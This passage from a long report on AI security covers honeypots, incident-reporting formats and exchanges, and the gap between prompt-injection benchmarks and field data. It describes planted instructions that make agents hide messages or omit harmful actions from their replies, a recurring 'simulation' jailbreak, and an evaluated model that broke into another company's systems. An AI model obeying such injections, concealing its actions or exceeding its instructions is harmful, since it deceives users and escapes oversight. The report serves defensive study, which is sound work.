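InferD also offered visitors fake keys and included a unique marker in some replies that would reveal whether someone later fed the text to another model. Nobody used a key, no marker came back, and no agent carried out a series of tool calls. Hammouchi and Lenzini reasonably attribute this to the deployment, since thieves have to find a planted key before they can use it, and the more capable visitors may have recognized the decoy. Their comparison with OWASP's list of tool-server risks nevertheless marks sequences of tool calls as observed in traffic, which seems to describe what the decoy could record rather than what it did record.

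### Open data and wider coverage

The academic studies are easier to check than the security firms' reports. Elzer and colleagues have released the requests they recorded, so readers can check how they classified each prompt. Hammouchi and Lenzini have released their software and describe their deployment as a trial of it, too small to support general claims about attackers. Wiz and Zenity both sell protection against the attacks they describe. Wiz doesn't give the number of decoys, visitors or attacks, so readers can't tell whether its three patterns describe thousands of intrusions or a handful. Zenity counts requests and addresses but doesn't state how many decoys it ran.

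The vendors' decoys have wider reach, and their data has more practical uses. Zenity's decoys cover several clouds and regions, which helps separate internet-wide scanning from local activity, and Wiz's decoys recorded what intruders did after they got in. Both firms publish addresses that defenders can block, and Zenity turns captured attacks into detection rules for its own product. Elzer and colleagues disguise source addresses to protect privacy, so their data can help a firm recognise a type of request but not block its sender.

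Openness is a particular drawback for honeypots. Ollure's code is public, so an attacker can look up its delays and standard replies and write a program to avoid the honeypot.

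## Incident reports and the exchanges that collect them

Organisations that run live AI systems can measure the harm that honeypots cannot, and they would record it in an incident report. But they often investigate AI security incidents internally and do not share what they learn, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

### What a useful report contains

Security teams usually record ordinary software flaws through the CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each publicly known flaw a number that defenders can use to look up the flaw and any patch. *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems need a fuller record. Whether an attack works can depend on a model's architecture, weights and settings, which its owner may regard as trade secrets. The weaknesses of AI models are also often well known,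 but it is unclear whether anyone exploits them.

Lists of flaws can also fail when people disagree about what counts as a flaw. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many machines. One of Ray's interfaces ran jobs without checking who had sent them. A dispute over whether this was a flaw or a feature kept it out of security scans, and attackers used it for seven months to steal data and mine cryptocurrency. One estimate put the cost of the hijacked machines at almost $1 billion. An early report from one victim could have warned other owners while the dispute went on.

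Bieringer and colleagues asked twelve industry experts what they wanted in an incident report. They combined the answers with fields from existing databases and from model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. The resulting report format has 30 fields in five parts. The table shows them filled in for the Alibaba Cloud case, in which the provider's responses to a developer's AI agent included requests for his login name and other details.

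| Part | Fields | Entry for the Alibaba Cloud case |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Incident ID; reporter; reporting organisation; date | A number from the database; the developer, under a pseudonym if he prefers; his employer, if he has one; 2026, with the day taken from his logs |
| AI system: the model | Type; version; detailed specification | Generative (a language model); version and model card, from the developer's settings |
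| AI system: its use | Lifecycle stage; physical or digital domain; intended use; actual use, if different | In operation; digital; querying a cloud service for the developer; no difference |
| AI system: its origins | Public training data; source of the weights; public code; system prompt | The model's maker would have to supply the first two; name and version of the agent software; the agent's standing instructions |
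| Incident: what happened | Materialisation status (found in a test or in a real attack); root cause; malicious intent; attack type | Found in ordinary use; the model reads data and instructions in one context; disputed, since the company called the text a countermeasure; indirect prompt injection |
| Incident: what was exposed | Target asset; hardware; access | The whole agent; played no part; the provider could put text into the model's input |
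| Incident: defences | Security measures; fail-safe measures | Any filters, and any step at which the agent had to ask for approval, from the developer's settings |
| Implications | Regulatory violation; resulting harm; security impact; generalisation to other systems | For a lawyer to decide; none known; a risk to confidentiality; any agent that reads the same responses |
| Appendix | Links to other incidents; comments | Other cases of site owners planting instructions for bots; the company acknowledged the text and said it would stop |

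The form has no field for what an agent can do. "Access" covers who can reach the model and its data, but not which tools the model can use, so a reader could not tell whether this agent was able to look up the login name. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not yet handle AI agents. Anyone who adopts it now should add a field for tools and permissions.

The system prompt poses a different problem, because a complete report would reveal to every reader the agent's instructions, which the planted text had asked for. Bieringer and colleagues discuss the same conflict over model weights, which a researcher would need to reproduce an attack but a company wants to keep secret. They suggest that a report could name the exact model version without releasing the model, or that a trusted third party could hold the details.

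It is also unclear whether the case counts as an incident. Under Bieringer and colleagues' definition, an AI security incident actually or potentially affects a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, whether its data stay secret, its results stay correct and it keeps running) *and* leads to harm, such as damage to property or a breach of people's rights. They say that this includes vulnerabilities and the findings of red teams. But a red team's finding normally harms nobody, and the Alibaba Cloud text is not known to have harmed anyone. Taken literally, the definition excludes cases that they want to include.

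Support for individual fields varies. Half of the experts asked for information about the model and for the attacker's intent, but only one asked for the system prompt, one for the hardware and one for access rights. When three members of the team used a draft to label incidents from existing databases, they mostly agreed, except on points such as the type of harm and whether other systems were at risk. Disagreement about other systems is a weakness, because a defender at another company would probably look at that field first. The team also leaves the study of how easily reporters can use the form to future work.

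Length is another obstacle. Bieringer and colleagues concede that critics may call their long list of questions a bureaucratic burden, and they describe it as an ideal from which others could draw a minimum set. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, an attack on one AI system will often work on others, so a researcher may want to warn a dozen organisations, and filling in their separate forms could take a day or more. A sensible first report might contain only the attack type, how the instruction reached the agent, what the agent could do and what it did. The rest could follow once the company has dealt with the attack.

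### Two public databases and a closed exchange

The AI Incident Database and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) are public collections run by non-profits. MITRE, which also maintains ATLAS, opened AI Incident Sharing, an exchange for members, in September 2024.

| Collection | Where reports come from | Who can check them | Who can read them | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Press reports and research papers | Editors and readers, against the published source | Anyone | 691 in June 2024, on all subjects |
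| AVID | Press reports and research papers | Editors and readers, against the published source | Anyone | 48 in June 2024, on all subjects |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Trusted contributors | MITRE, though its launch account describes no check for accuracy | Trusted contributors, in anonymised form | No count given at launch |

The entry counts come from Bieringer and colleagues and are more than two years old. They also cover much more than attacks on AI systems, because both public databases include unethical uses of AI and crimes committed with it. Bieringer and colleagues knew of only one collection focused on AI security. It held 32 incidents, which several of the same researchers had compiled from anonymous reports.

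Readers of the public databases can trace an entry back to the original story. But journalists seldom have the victim's logs, and an editor working from an article cannot fill in details it omits. MITRE's contributors can supply those details first-hand. However, outsiders cannot see the reports, and even members may find it hard to question an account when they do not know who submitted it.

Colter and colleagues based MITRE's reports on the STIX 2.1 bundle, a file containing some objects that describe things and others that link them. For the Alibaba Cloud case, one object could describe indirect prompt injection, another could describe the address that sent the text, and a third could link the two. Standard STIX has no object for a system prompt or a training set, so a format for AI incidents has to add its own.

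MITRE asks which parts of the AI system an attack affected, who used the system, who attacked it and how the victim noticed. Fifteen organisations helped with the wider project, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information sharing and analysis center. Their involvement suggests that large companies see a use for such an exchange, but it isn't evidence that they have reported many incidents to it.

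### A playbook in use and two exchanges on paper

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an AI cybersecurity playbook in January 2025 through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with private companies. The playbook explains how companies that build or use AI systems can voluntarily report incidents and flaws. It includes checklists of what to send CISA and describes how the agency can pass the information to other partners. Companies can follow it today because CISA already takes reports.

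The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Department of Homeland Security create and run an AI-ISAC, a center through which operators of critical infrastructure could exchange information about threats to AI. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that it would be the first ISAC not tied to a particular sector. The center was still a plan in February 2026, when Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

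IT-ISAC, the existing center for information technology companies, responded to the plan with a post titled *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the idea has merit. A bank already knows and trusts the other members of its center, and an attack on its fraud detector may matter mostly to other banks. The case for a new center is stronger for attacks on general-purpose models, because a hospital and a bank may run the same one.

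The third exchange is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed on 4 August 2026. The alliance has more than 120 members, and contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft. Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and, where appropriate, publish tests, detection rules and advice based on them. The Linux Foundation describes the draft as a request for comments and not a finished specification, so SAFE could not yet accept reports in August.

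The draft would give members 72 hours to notify customers of a credible data exposure, four business days to report to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, with some allowance for security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A newsletter from the software company TinyFish, *flight recorders without immunity*, adds that the affected organisation would be told immediately and that a report on repairs would follow within 90 days.

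These rules don't fit easily with the promise of confidentiality, because a company that reports privately in the first week would know it may have to publish some account within the month. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a framework that would require participants to disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records. By contrast, the Linux Foundation's own model, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, is voluntary as well as confidential.

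SAFE also covers more than attacks on AI systems. The alliance proposed it weeks after an OpenAI model under evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* discusses it mainly as a response to agents that do harm. Defenders need to know when an agent exceeds its instructions with no attacker involved, but counting the event as an attack would distort the figures. So SAFE's reports would need a field for malicious intent, like the one in Bieringer and colleagues' form.

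Another federal scheme, Gold Eagle, is already running. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, it sorts reports of software vulnerabilities that people have found *with* AI, removes duplicates and passes valid reports into CISA's existing disclosure system. It could be useful if someone's AI tool found a flaw in a gateway such as LiteLLM, but it would not be the place to report a planted instruction that an assistant obeyed.

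### The 2015 Act and its expiry date

US companies that share threat information rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency. It applies to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share voluntarily with one another or with the government. The law firm Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists its main protections:

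- Companies do not face antitrust liability for exchanging cybersecurity information with each other.
- They are not liable for monitoring their own systems for security purposes, or for disclosing personal information related to a threat.
- Members of the public cannot obtain the shared information through freedom-of-information laws.
- Companies keep legal privilege and trade secret protection for what they share.
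- Federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity purposes.

The Act also overrides conflicting state law. In *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), another law firm, Wiley Rein, considers this critical because it lets companies share information without fear of ruinous lawsuits.

The Act is in force at the start of December 2026, but only through 11 December. It first expired on 30 September 2025, the date Congress had originally set. A funding law restored it on 12 November 2025 until the end of January. After another short lapse, Congress renewed it retroactively in February 2026, through 30 September. President Trump signed the latest extension, part of a stopgap funding law, on 2 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*.

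Congress will decide whether the Act survives the rest of December. On 1 December the parties had not agreed on further funding. The White House had suggested another stopgap that could run to 31 March, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. The Act's last three extensions came in funding laws, so another stopgap is probably the easiest way to avoid a third lapse, if Congress includes the Act again.

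A longer renewal has wide support. The House's defence policy bill would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, and 35 business associations asked Congress in November to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate had not begun debating its own version by then. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported in October that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

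The uncertainty also affects the newer schemes. Industry associations told House leaders in a July letter that Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The associations were lobbying for an extension and may have overstated the danger, but a company deciding whether to join an exchange for several years would reasonably want the law to last longer than ten weeks.

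Even while it is in force, the Act may not cover everything in an AI incident report. A planted instruction and the address it came from seem to fit the idea of a threat indicator well, but a model's intended use and the source of its weights fit less obviously. An agent that misbehaves without an attacker may produce no threat indicator, which matters for SAFE.

### Why firms stay silent

Liability is the hardest obstacle to remove. The Act protects a company when it shares information, but none of the protections on Perkins Coie's list covers a customer's claim for losses from the attack. A frank report on which safeguards failed, and why, could help that customer's lawyers. The company is therefore safer not writing the report, even though other companies would benefit from reading it.

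Aviation deals with this by law. TinyFish points out that the reports are held by NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration because NASA, unlike the FAA, has no power to punish pilots. People who file reports can also qualify for a waiver of penalties, and NASA removes identifying details before a report enters the database. TinyFish argues that SAFE has no independent holder of the data, no immunity and no legal safe harbour.

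The point about immunity seems right, though a software vendor's newsletter is not a strong source for a legal argument. A private alliance cannot waive a regulator's penalties or a customer's right to sue, so immunity would need legislation. The Linux Foundation describes SAFE as respecting existing legal obligations. Its proposal does, however, include independent governance with no single vendor in control, so the alliance could arrange for a neutral party to hold the data without waiting for Congress.

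Reputation is easier to protect, since an exchange can leave out the company's name. Merveille's story of the agent that stopped logging an attacker's traffic became public without the victim's name, so nobody else can check it. Removing the name may not hide the company, because a report that gives the version of a customised model, its system prompt and the date could identify the company to anyone who knows its products. A closed group such as MITRE's limits the damage if this happens, because fewer people see the report.

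Customer data raises a narrower problem. An assistant's logs contain the emails and documents it was reading when it was attacked, most of which are of no use to other defenders. A company can usually extract the planted instruction and describe the rest in general terms, such as "a request to summarise an inbox". Other defenders will find the attack harder to reproduce exactly, but they can normally still write a detection rule. The Act's protection for personal information is most useful when the attack cannot be described without that information.

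Governments can also make reporting compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office and national authorities. Compulsory reporting covers companies that would never volunteer, but other companies learn nothing from the reports unless regulators pass on the technical details. A company that fears a penalty also has reason to report no more than the law requires.

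### Why near misses may be worth reporting

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an assistant may read a planted instruction and ignore it, or try to follow it and fail because it lacks permission. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, in line with the safety literature, but notes that there was no generally accepted definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

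Near misses are attractive partly because they are easier to admit. Nobody has lost anything, so there is usually no customer with a claim and less for the press to report. They also contain information that would otherwise be lost. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that he expects them to be SAFE's most valuable reports, because breaches make the news but an agent that tests a boundary and fails does not. He added that an agent's failure often leaves no flaw to patch and no signature to match, so a description of its behaviour may be all that other companies can use.

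An exchange that accepted only reports of harm could miss most attacks. In Khodayari and colleagues' test, models followed planted instructions in about 1.6 per cent of runs. Suppose, for illustration, that working agents obeyed at the same rate and that one obeyed instruction in ten did damage. In 625 encounters, agents would ignore the instruction 615 times, obey it harmlessly nine times and cause harm once. The exchange would receive only the harmful case, so it could not estimate how often agents encounter attacks or how often they obey.

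The same numbers explain why companies resist reporting everything. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, argues in its *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) that not every anomaly or near miss should trigger a formal report, although such events may still matter for safety. The Forum's members would have to write the reports, so they have an interest in a high threshold, but 615 separate reports of an agent ignoring a web page would not be useful.

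An exchange could treat the two kinds of near miss differently. The nine cases in which the agent obeyed deserve individual reports, because they show which safeguard worked after the model failed. For the other 615, a monthly total by attack class would be enough, along with the number of pages or messages the agents read. Companies with better monitoring will record more near misses of both kinds, so ranking members by these totals would penalize them for monitoring well.

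## Laboratory attack tests compared with field observation

Few companies publish figures for how often their agents follow planted instructions, so most estimates come from laboratory tests. In 2026 testers reported attack success rates from zero to over 94 per cent. Some of that range reflects differences between models, but much of it comes from how testers design and score their tests.

### How a prompt-injection benchmark works

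A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that researchers can repeat on different models. An early one for indirect prompt injection is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It tests agents that use tools and has 97 tasks, according to VentureBeat. Newer tests follow the same basic plan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a typical scenario:

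1. A user gives the agent an ordinary task, in this case to check an inbox for urgent messages.
2. The tester plants an instruction in something the agent will read. Here a marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.
3. A success check decides whether the attack worked. A program looks for the command that marks the message as read, and a second model judges whether the agent's reply hides what happened.
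4. The tester repeats this with many attacks and divides the successes by the attempts, which gives the attack success rate.

In laboratory tests, every run exposes the model to the payload. Anthropic, for example, selects the environments for its browser tests so that the model always views the attack. A success rate of 5 per cent therefore means that the attack succeeds in 5 per cent of encounters under test conditions, while an agent in ordinary use may go months without encountering an attack.

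How a test judges success can by itself change the measured success rate of attacks. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 40 tasks, reports a success rate of 19.6 per cent when a language model judged the runs and 15.4 per cent when an automatic rule-based check did. It also reports that GPT-4o-mini's completion rate for the user's tasks fell from 77.5 to 62.6 per cent under attack, as judged by the language model. A test that records only whether an agent obeys the attacker may therefore miss part of the damage.

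Fixed tests also become outdated quickly. Dziemian and colleagues note that AgentDojo does not cover coding agents or agents that operate a computer screen, and that it has no programme of updates. Developers train their models to resist known kinds of attack, and eventually nearly every new model passes. Anthropic has stopped reporting the Agent Red Teaming benchmark for this reason, and warns that a model can do well against a fixed set of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

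### Results from 2026

Developers now often report the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in several attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In Anthropic's tests, a single attempt on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. The formula predicts about 38 per cent for 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0 per cent, probably because the model's weaknesses are concentrated in some scenarios and repeated attempts at the others achieve little.

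The 15-attempt figures below come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety document published with the model in July 2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and a public tracker launched later in 2026 by Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems for weaknesses. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the tracker's results.

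| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan's tracker |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan's tracker |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan's tracker |

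GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice because Anthropic and OpenAI both tested it with attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI used 1,810 from the first quarter and April. The April attacks may account for OpenAI's higher figure. The seven-point gap between the two results is larger than the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so small differences between rows from different sources mean little. The gap between 2 and 94 per cent is too large for a difference in sources to explain.

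Secondary reports can make the numbers harder to interpret. Fakti.bg gives Gemini 4 Argon's attack success rate as 2.3 per cent without mentioning that the figure covers 15 attempts. A reader would take it as the chance that a single attempt works, which must be lower than 2.3 per cent.

A model's score in one setting is also a poor guide to its score in another. Claude Mythos 5 obeyed 0.45 per cent of attacks in Anthropic's coding tests and 29.7 per cent in its browser tests. The browser figure fell to zero across 129 scenarios when Anthropic switched on its strongest safeguards, which scan what the agent reads and separately block dangerous actions. For someone choosing a browser agent, the software around the model may matter more than the model itself.

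The coding figures probably make the models look somewhat safer than they are, because the automated attacker had trained on earlier models and did not adapt to the new ones. In OpenAI's internal tests, its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 3.77 per cent of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21 per cent on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, so part of the improvement may be resistance to GPT-Red in particular. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in a working product.

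### A competition with 272,000 attempts

A public competition falls between a benchmark and field observation, since outsiders invent the attacks but the organisers choose the targets. Dziemian and colleagues ran one with a prize fund of $40,000. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. To succeed, an attack usually had to trigger a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply.

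Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On most models, successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks, in which he or she told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

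Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the agent's whole conversation before writing the attack, and they knew exactly which action to trigger.

This is right about the attackers' knowledge, but the rates could still understate the danger of a finished payload because the denominator includes every draft that participants tried, even those they never submitted for judging. About 13 per cent of the 67,634 submitted attacks succeeded. When the researchers reran winning attacks on the same model, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. A criminal who practises in private and plants only the best version could therefore succeed much more often than 0.5 per cent of the time.

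Results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model that several groups tested, show how much the choice of denominator matters. The figures also come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Anthropic's post on browser safeguards.

| Success rate | What the testers counted |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | All attempts in the competition |
| 1.4% | Attacks in a browser by a program that adapts to the model, with improved safeguards |
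| 2.5% | Selected attacks that had each beaten at least one model in the competition |
| 4.7% | One "very strong" attack from another Gray Swan benchmark |
| 8.0% | The same browser attacks without safeguards |
| 35.1% | Competition scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded (13 of 37) |
| 63% | At least one success in 100 attempts on that other Gray Swan benchmark |

The last two rows are the relevant ones for a buyer concerned about persistent attackers. The risk from a single poisoned page is closer to one of the single-attempt rates, and which one depends on the quality of the payload.

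### Testing payloads found on real pages

Competition entrants write attacks to win, whereas Khodayari and colleagues tested payloads that site owners and others had planted on the web for their own reasons. The team removed duplicates, drew 100 instructions at random, and used them in 5,200 runs with 13 models. They read each reply to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of summarising the page.

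| Page format | What the model receives | Followed the instruction | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words, without any markup | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | The page's code, including scripts and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | A structured description of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | Everything the server sent, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

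Khodayari and colleagues attribute the pattern to the clues each format preserves. Most of the instructions were hidden on the original page. The page's code shows a model that an instruction is in a comment or an invisible box, but in plain text the instruction looks like any other sentence.

They also warn that the low rates for HTML and raw responses do not prove resistance. Many of these pages were too long for the models, which failed before producing a usable answer. Excluding the failed runs raises the rates only to about 1.4 per cent for HTML and 0.3 per cent for raw responses. This correction is incomplete because the small models were both the most sensitive to long inputs and the most likely to comply. The snapshot is better evidence for the explanation, since it caused few errors and its rate was still less than a third of that for plain text.

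The three smallest models followed 8 per cent of the plain-text instructions, or about 24 of 300 runs, which was the highest rate. The other groups of models followed between 2.4 and 3.4 per cent. The fair comparison for the structured formats, at 0.2 to 1.1 per cent, is the plain-text figure of 3.9 per cent in the table. Using 8 per cent instead would exaggerate the effect of structure, because the figures for structured formats are averages for all 13 models.

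The commercial models pointed out the planted instruction in about 25% of their runs, and the small models in about 5%. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

This test counted each distinct instruction once, however many sites carried it, so the overall rate of 1.6 per cent is an average over different wordings. An agent on the open web would encounter the common wordings far more often than the rare ones.

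The rate is much lower than *INFUSE*'s 19.6 per cent, partly because most of the real payloads were short, generic instructions not tuned to a particular model. The models and tasks also differed, so comparing the two percentages cannot measure exactly how much weaker real payloads are. Some real payloads work better. The fake documentation page that got four of Zscaler's 26 models to pay was written for an agent with a particular problem and a means of payment.

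### What field observation adds

Zenity Labs argues that AI security researchers are "mainly observing ourselves" and should also observe attackers. The firm made this argument while introducing its own decoys, but it is right that taxonomies built from telemetry or crawls can provide three kinds of information that laboratory tests cannot.

Dziemian and colleagues ranked attack strategies by success rate, and fake reasoning steps came first at 4.3 per cent. The ranking does not measure how many attackers use each strategy. In the field, Khodayari and colleagues found plain orders to drop the current task in 99 per cent of instructions. A company that wants to block the attacks its agents will meet this month should start with those orders, even if other strategies work better in competitions.

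Field data also show what attackers want. The 28 scenarios behind Anthropic's figures all involve serious harm, such as data theft, destruction of files or unauthorised payments. Most of the instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' collection were meant to produce garbage output, and hardly any to obtain data. A company that scrapes the web could choose a model with an excellent benchmark score without knowing whether planted text will fill its data set with random numbers.

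Finally, repeated observation can show changes in attackers' behavior. A fixed benchmark can't, because its attacks stay the same and any difference in scores between a model and its predecessor comes from the models. If a crawler searches for the same phrases every few months and adjusts for the number of pages, a change in the results can indicate a change in the behavior of the people planting those phrases. Google attempted this with its scans from November and February but did not publish its counts.

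### What field observation misses

The most serious objection is that detectors find the kinds of attack they were built to recognise, which partly explains the 99 per cent. An attacker could write the simulation attack that worked in 21 competition scenarios without using any familiar override phrase. A taxonomy based on such a detector may lack a class for a new technique until someone finds an example by other means.

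Successful attacks are also less likely than failed ones to leave a record. In the competition, about 16 per cent of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the harmful action, and in roughly half of those the agent's reply gave no sign of it. A user who saw only the reply would not have known to report the attack. Products that log every tool call make some of these attacks detectable, but somebody still has to notice the one call among hundreds that the user did not want.

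Readers can seldom check private data. Unit 42, for example, gives percentages without a sample size. Laboratory work is only partly easier to check. Dziemian and colleagues published their test software and 95 attacks on one open model, but reserved most of the attacks for developers and government institutes. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its tests with GPT-Red.

Commercial interest also affects both kinds of evidence. Security vendors benefit when attacks look common and dangerous, while low success rates make model developers look good. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the vendor PromptArmor, claims to be the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. According to iAfrica, however, Gray Swan's tracker shows that model being compromised 2.5 per cent of the time within 15 attacks. PromptArmor may have written its claim before the tracker appeared, but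 a buyer who read only one of these sources would get the wrong impression.

More openness would reduce the problems of private data and commercial interest. It would help much less with unknown techniques and hidden successes, because a firm cannot publish what it failed to detect. Laboratory tests are valuable here because the tester knows where every payload is and can count the ones a detector misses.

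### Combining the two in an estimate of harm

A defender who has both kinds of evidence can estimate expected harm:

expected harm = encounter rate × success probability × damage per success

Suppose attack A succeeds in 60 per cent of encounters but appears on only 0.1 pages per million, while attack B succeeds in 2 per cent of encounters and appears on 8 pages per million. The figure of 8 is about the rate for all planted instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' crawl, and the other numbers are invented.

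| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per million pages read | 0.1 | 8 |
| Success probability | 60% | 2% |
| Successes per million pages read | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Damage per success | $5,000 | $100 |
| Expected loss per million pages read | $300 | $16 |

A benchmark would rank A far above B, because A is 30 times as likely to work. But B succeeds more often in practice, about once in 6 million pages compared with once in 17 million for A. If both did the same damage, the defender should deal with B first.

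Accounting for damage can reverse the ranking again. A is the greater threat whenever one successful A attack does more than about 2.7 times as much damage as one successful B attack (0.16 divided by 0.06). In the table, A makes an agent send a payment and B spoils a summary, so A does nearly 19 times as much damage overall.

The least reliable input limits the accuracy of the estimate, and that input will often be the encounter rate. If attackers hide A well and a crawler finds only a third of the copies, the true rate is 0.3 per million pages. A would then succeed 0.18 times per million pages and rank above B even if both did equal damage. The success probability can be just as unreliable if the tester used plain text but the company's agent reads snapshots.

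The defender can also change the inputs. Taking away the agent's payment tool would prevent most of the damage from A, even if the model followed the instruction. Giving the agent structured pages instead of plain text might reduce B's chance of success.

### Putting field payloads into benchmarks

Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, because they answer different questions:

| Question | Best source |
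|---|---|
| Will this model obey this instruction? | A laboratory test with the same tools and page format |
| Does a new filter help? | The same test with the filter on and off |
| How often will agents encounter the instruction? | Telemetry from products that sit between agents and pages |
| What do attackers want, and is it changing? | Field observation repeated with the same method |
| Has anyone lost anything? | Incident reports |

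Researchers can still make laboratory tests more realistic by using payloads from real attacks. Khodayari and colleagues have published a suitable collection and have also given their payloads to the design company Canva, among others, to test its agents.

A tester should begin by removing near-copies, because a small set of templates makes up most of that collection. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large set of attacks may contain the same one many times.

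The tester can then put each payload back in the header, comment or footer where it was found, and replace any live address or payment account with a harmless one. The agent should have the tools and task that a real visitor to such a page would give it. The agent in the 5,200 trials could only write summaries, so those trials could not show whether it would have sent the money.

It would be worth publishing one average that counts each template equally, to show how the agent handles a variety of attacks, and another that weights each template by the number of sites that carry it, which is closer to what the agent will encounter. A single average hides the difference between an agent that fails on one common payload and one that fails on ten rare payloads.

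PromptArmor takes a looser approach, using attack chains from its threat intelligence to generate synthetic attacks on office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. These attacks can cover private workflows that no web crawl reaches, and they are new to developers. But because PromptArmor invents these attacks, their mix can't be used to estimate how often each kind occurs in the field.

Published payloads lose their value as a test once developers start training on them. Testers therefore need a steady supply of new ones and should keep some unpublished. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition every quarter for a similar reason, and security firms could contribute payloads from the attacks their products detect.

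Security firms could also run each newly detected payload on a few current models and attach the success rate to the indicator they share. Other firms would then know which indicators need attention first, which they cannot learn from a severity rating based on the attacker's intent.

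## How the Cyber Threat Alliance turns a finding into a protection

A new detection helps only customers of the firm that found it until other firms build it into their products. Palo Alto Networks shared Unit 42's findings on instructions planted in web pages with the other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, several of which are its competitors.

### From a handshake to a non-profit

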